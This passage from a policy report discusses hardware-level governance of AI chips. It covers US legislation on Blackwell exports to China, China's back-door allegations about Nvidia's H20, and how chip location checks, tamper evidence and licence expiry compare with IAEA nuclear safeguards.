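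The bill is not yet law. On the day of the hearing, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act.

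### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume selling the H20 in China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "back door" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

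Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors for remote control, and China published no evidence of any. The regulator may also have wanted to steer buyers towards Chinese chips or gain an advantage in trade talks. But there was some reason for suspicion. In August Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Buyers who cannot inspect a chip's billions of transistors must rely on the seller's assurance that it has no hidden function, and Nvidia, which sold the H20, was subject to American law.

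### Consent, tampering and replacement

Finland had accepted IAEA safeguards decades before anyone designed the encapsulation plant. Posiva also benefits from the measurements, which confirm that the power companies have described their fuel correctly. Inspectors can hold back a cask, but they cannot shut down the plant from Vienna. Among chip mechanisms, location checks and signed records are the most similar to this arrangement because they only provide information. An expiring chip licence gives an outsider a power over the buyer's equipment that the IAEA has never had.

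Chip location checks may not need China's consent, because smugglers usually obtain chips through companies in other countries. A cloud company in Malaysia might accept tracking in return for easier access to chips, much as nuclear customers accept safeguards in return for reactors. If its chips stopped responding to the checks, Nvidia or BIS could refuse to supply more. The missing chips would still work, though, unless they required a licence that expired.

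Protection against tampering also depends on governments consenting to inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips need not withstand every attack, provided an attack leaves traces, as a broken IAEA seal does. It notes that even a government with advanced laboratories could not easily alter thousands of chips one by one. But inspectors would have to examine the chips to find the traces, so a government that refused inspections would have little to fear from leaving them. An agreement between the United States and China could provide for inspections. Publishing the security processor's design would also help, since both sides could study it, though they would still need to confirm that the factory had followed it.

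New functions are easier to add to chips than to nuclear plants because chip designers can include them in their next product, whereas Posiva cannot rebuild its plant every few years. Chips that already have secret keys can get location checks through software, but nobody can add security blocks to finished silicon. At recent growth rates, a new requirement would cover more than 90% of the world's computing power within three years, but only if all chipmakers complied. Huawei would not have to comply, and mandatory tracking would give buyers outside China another reason to consider its chips.
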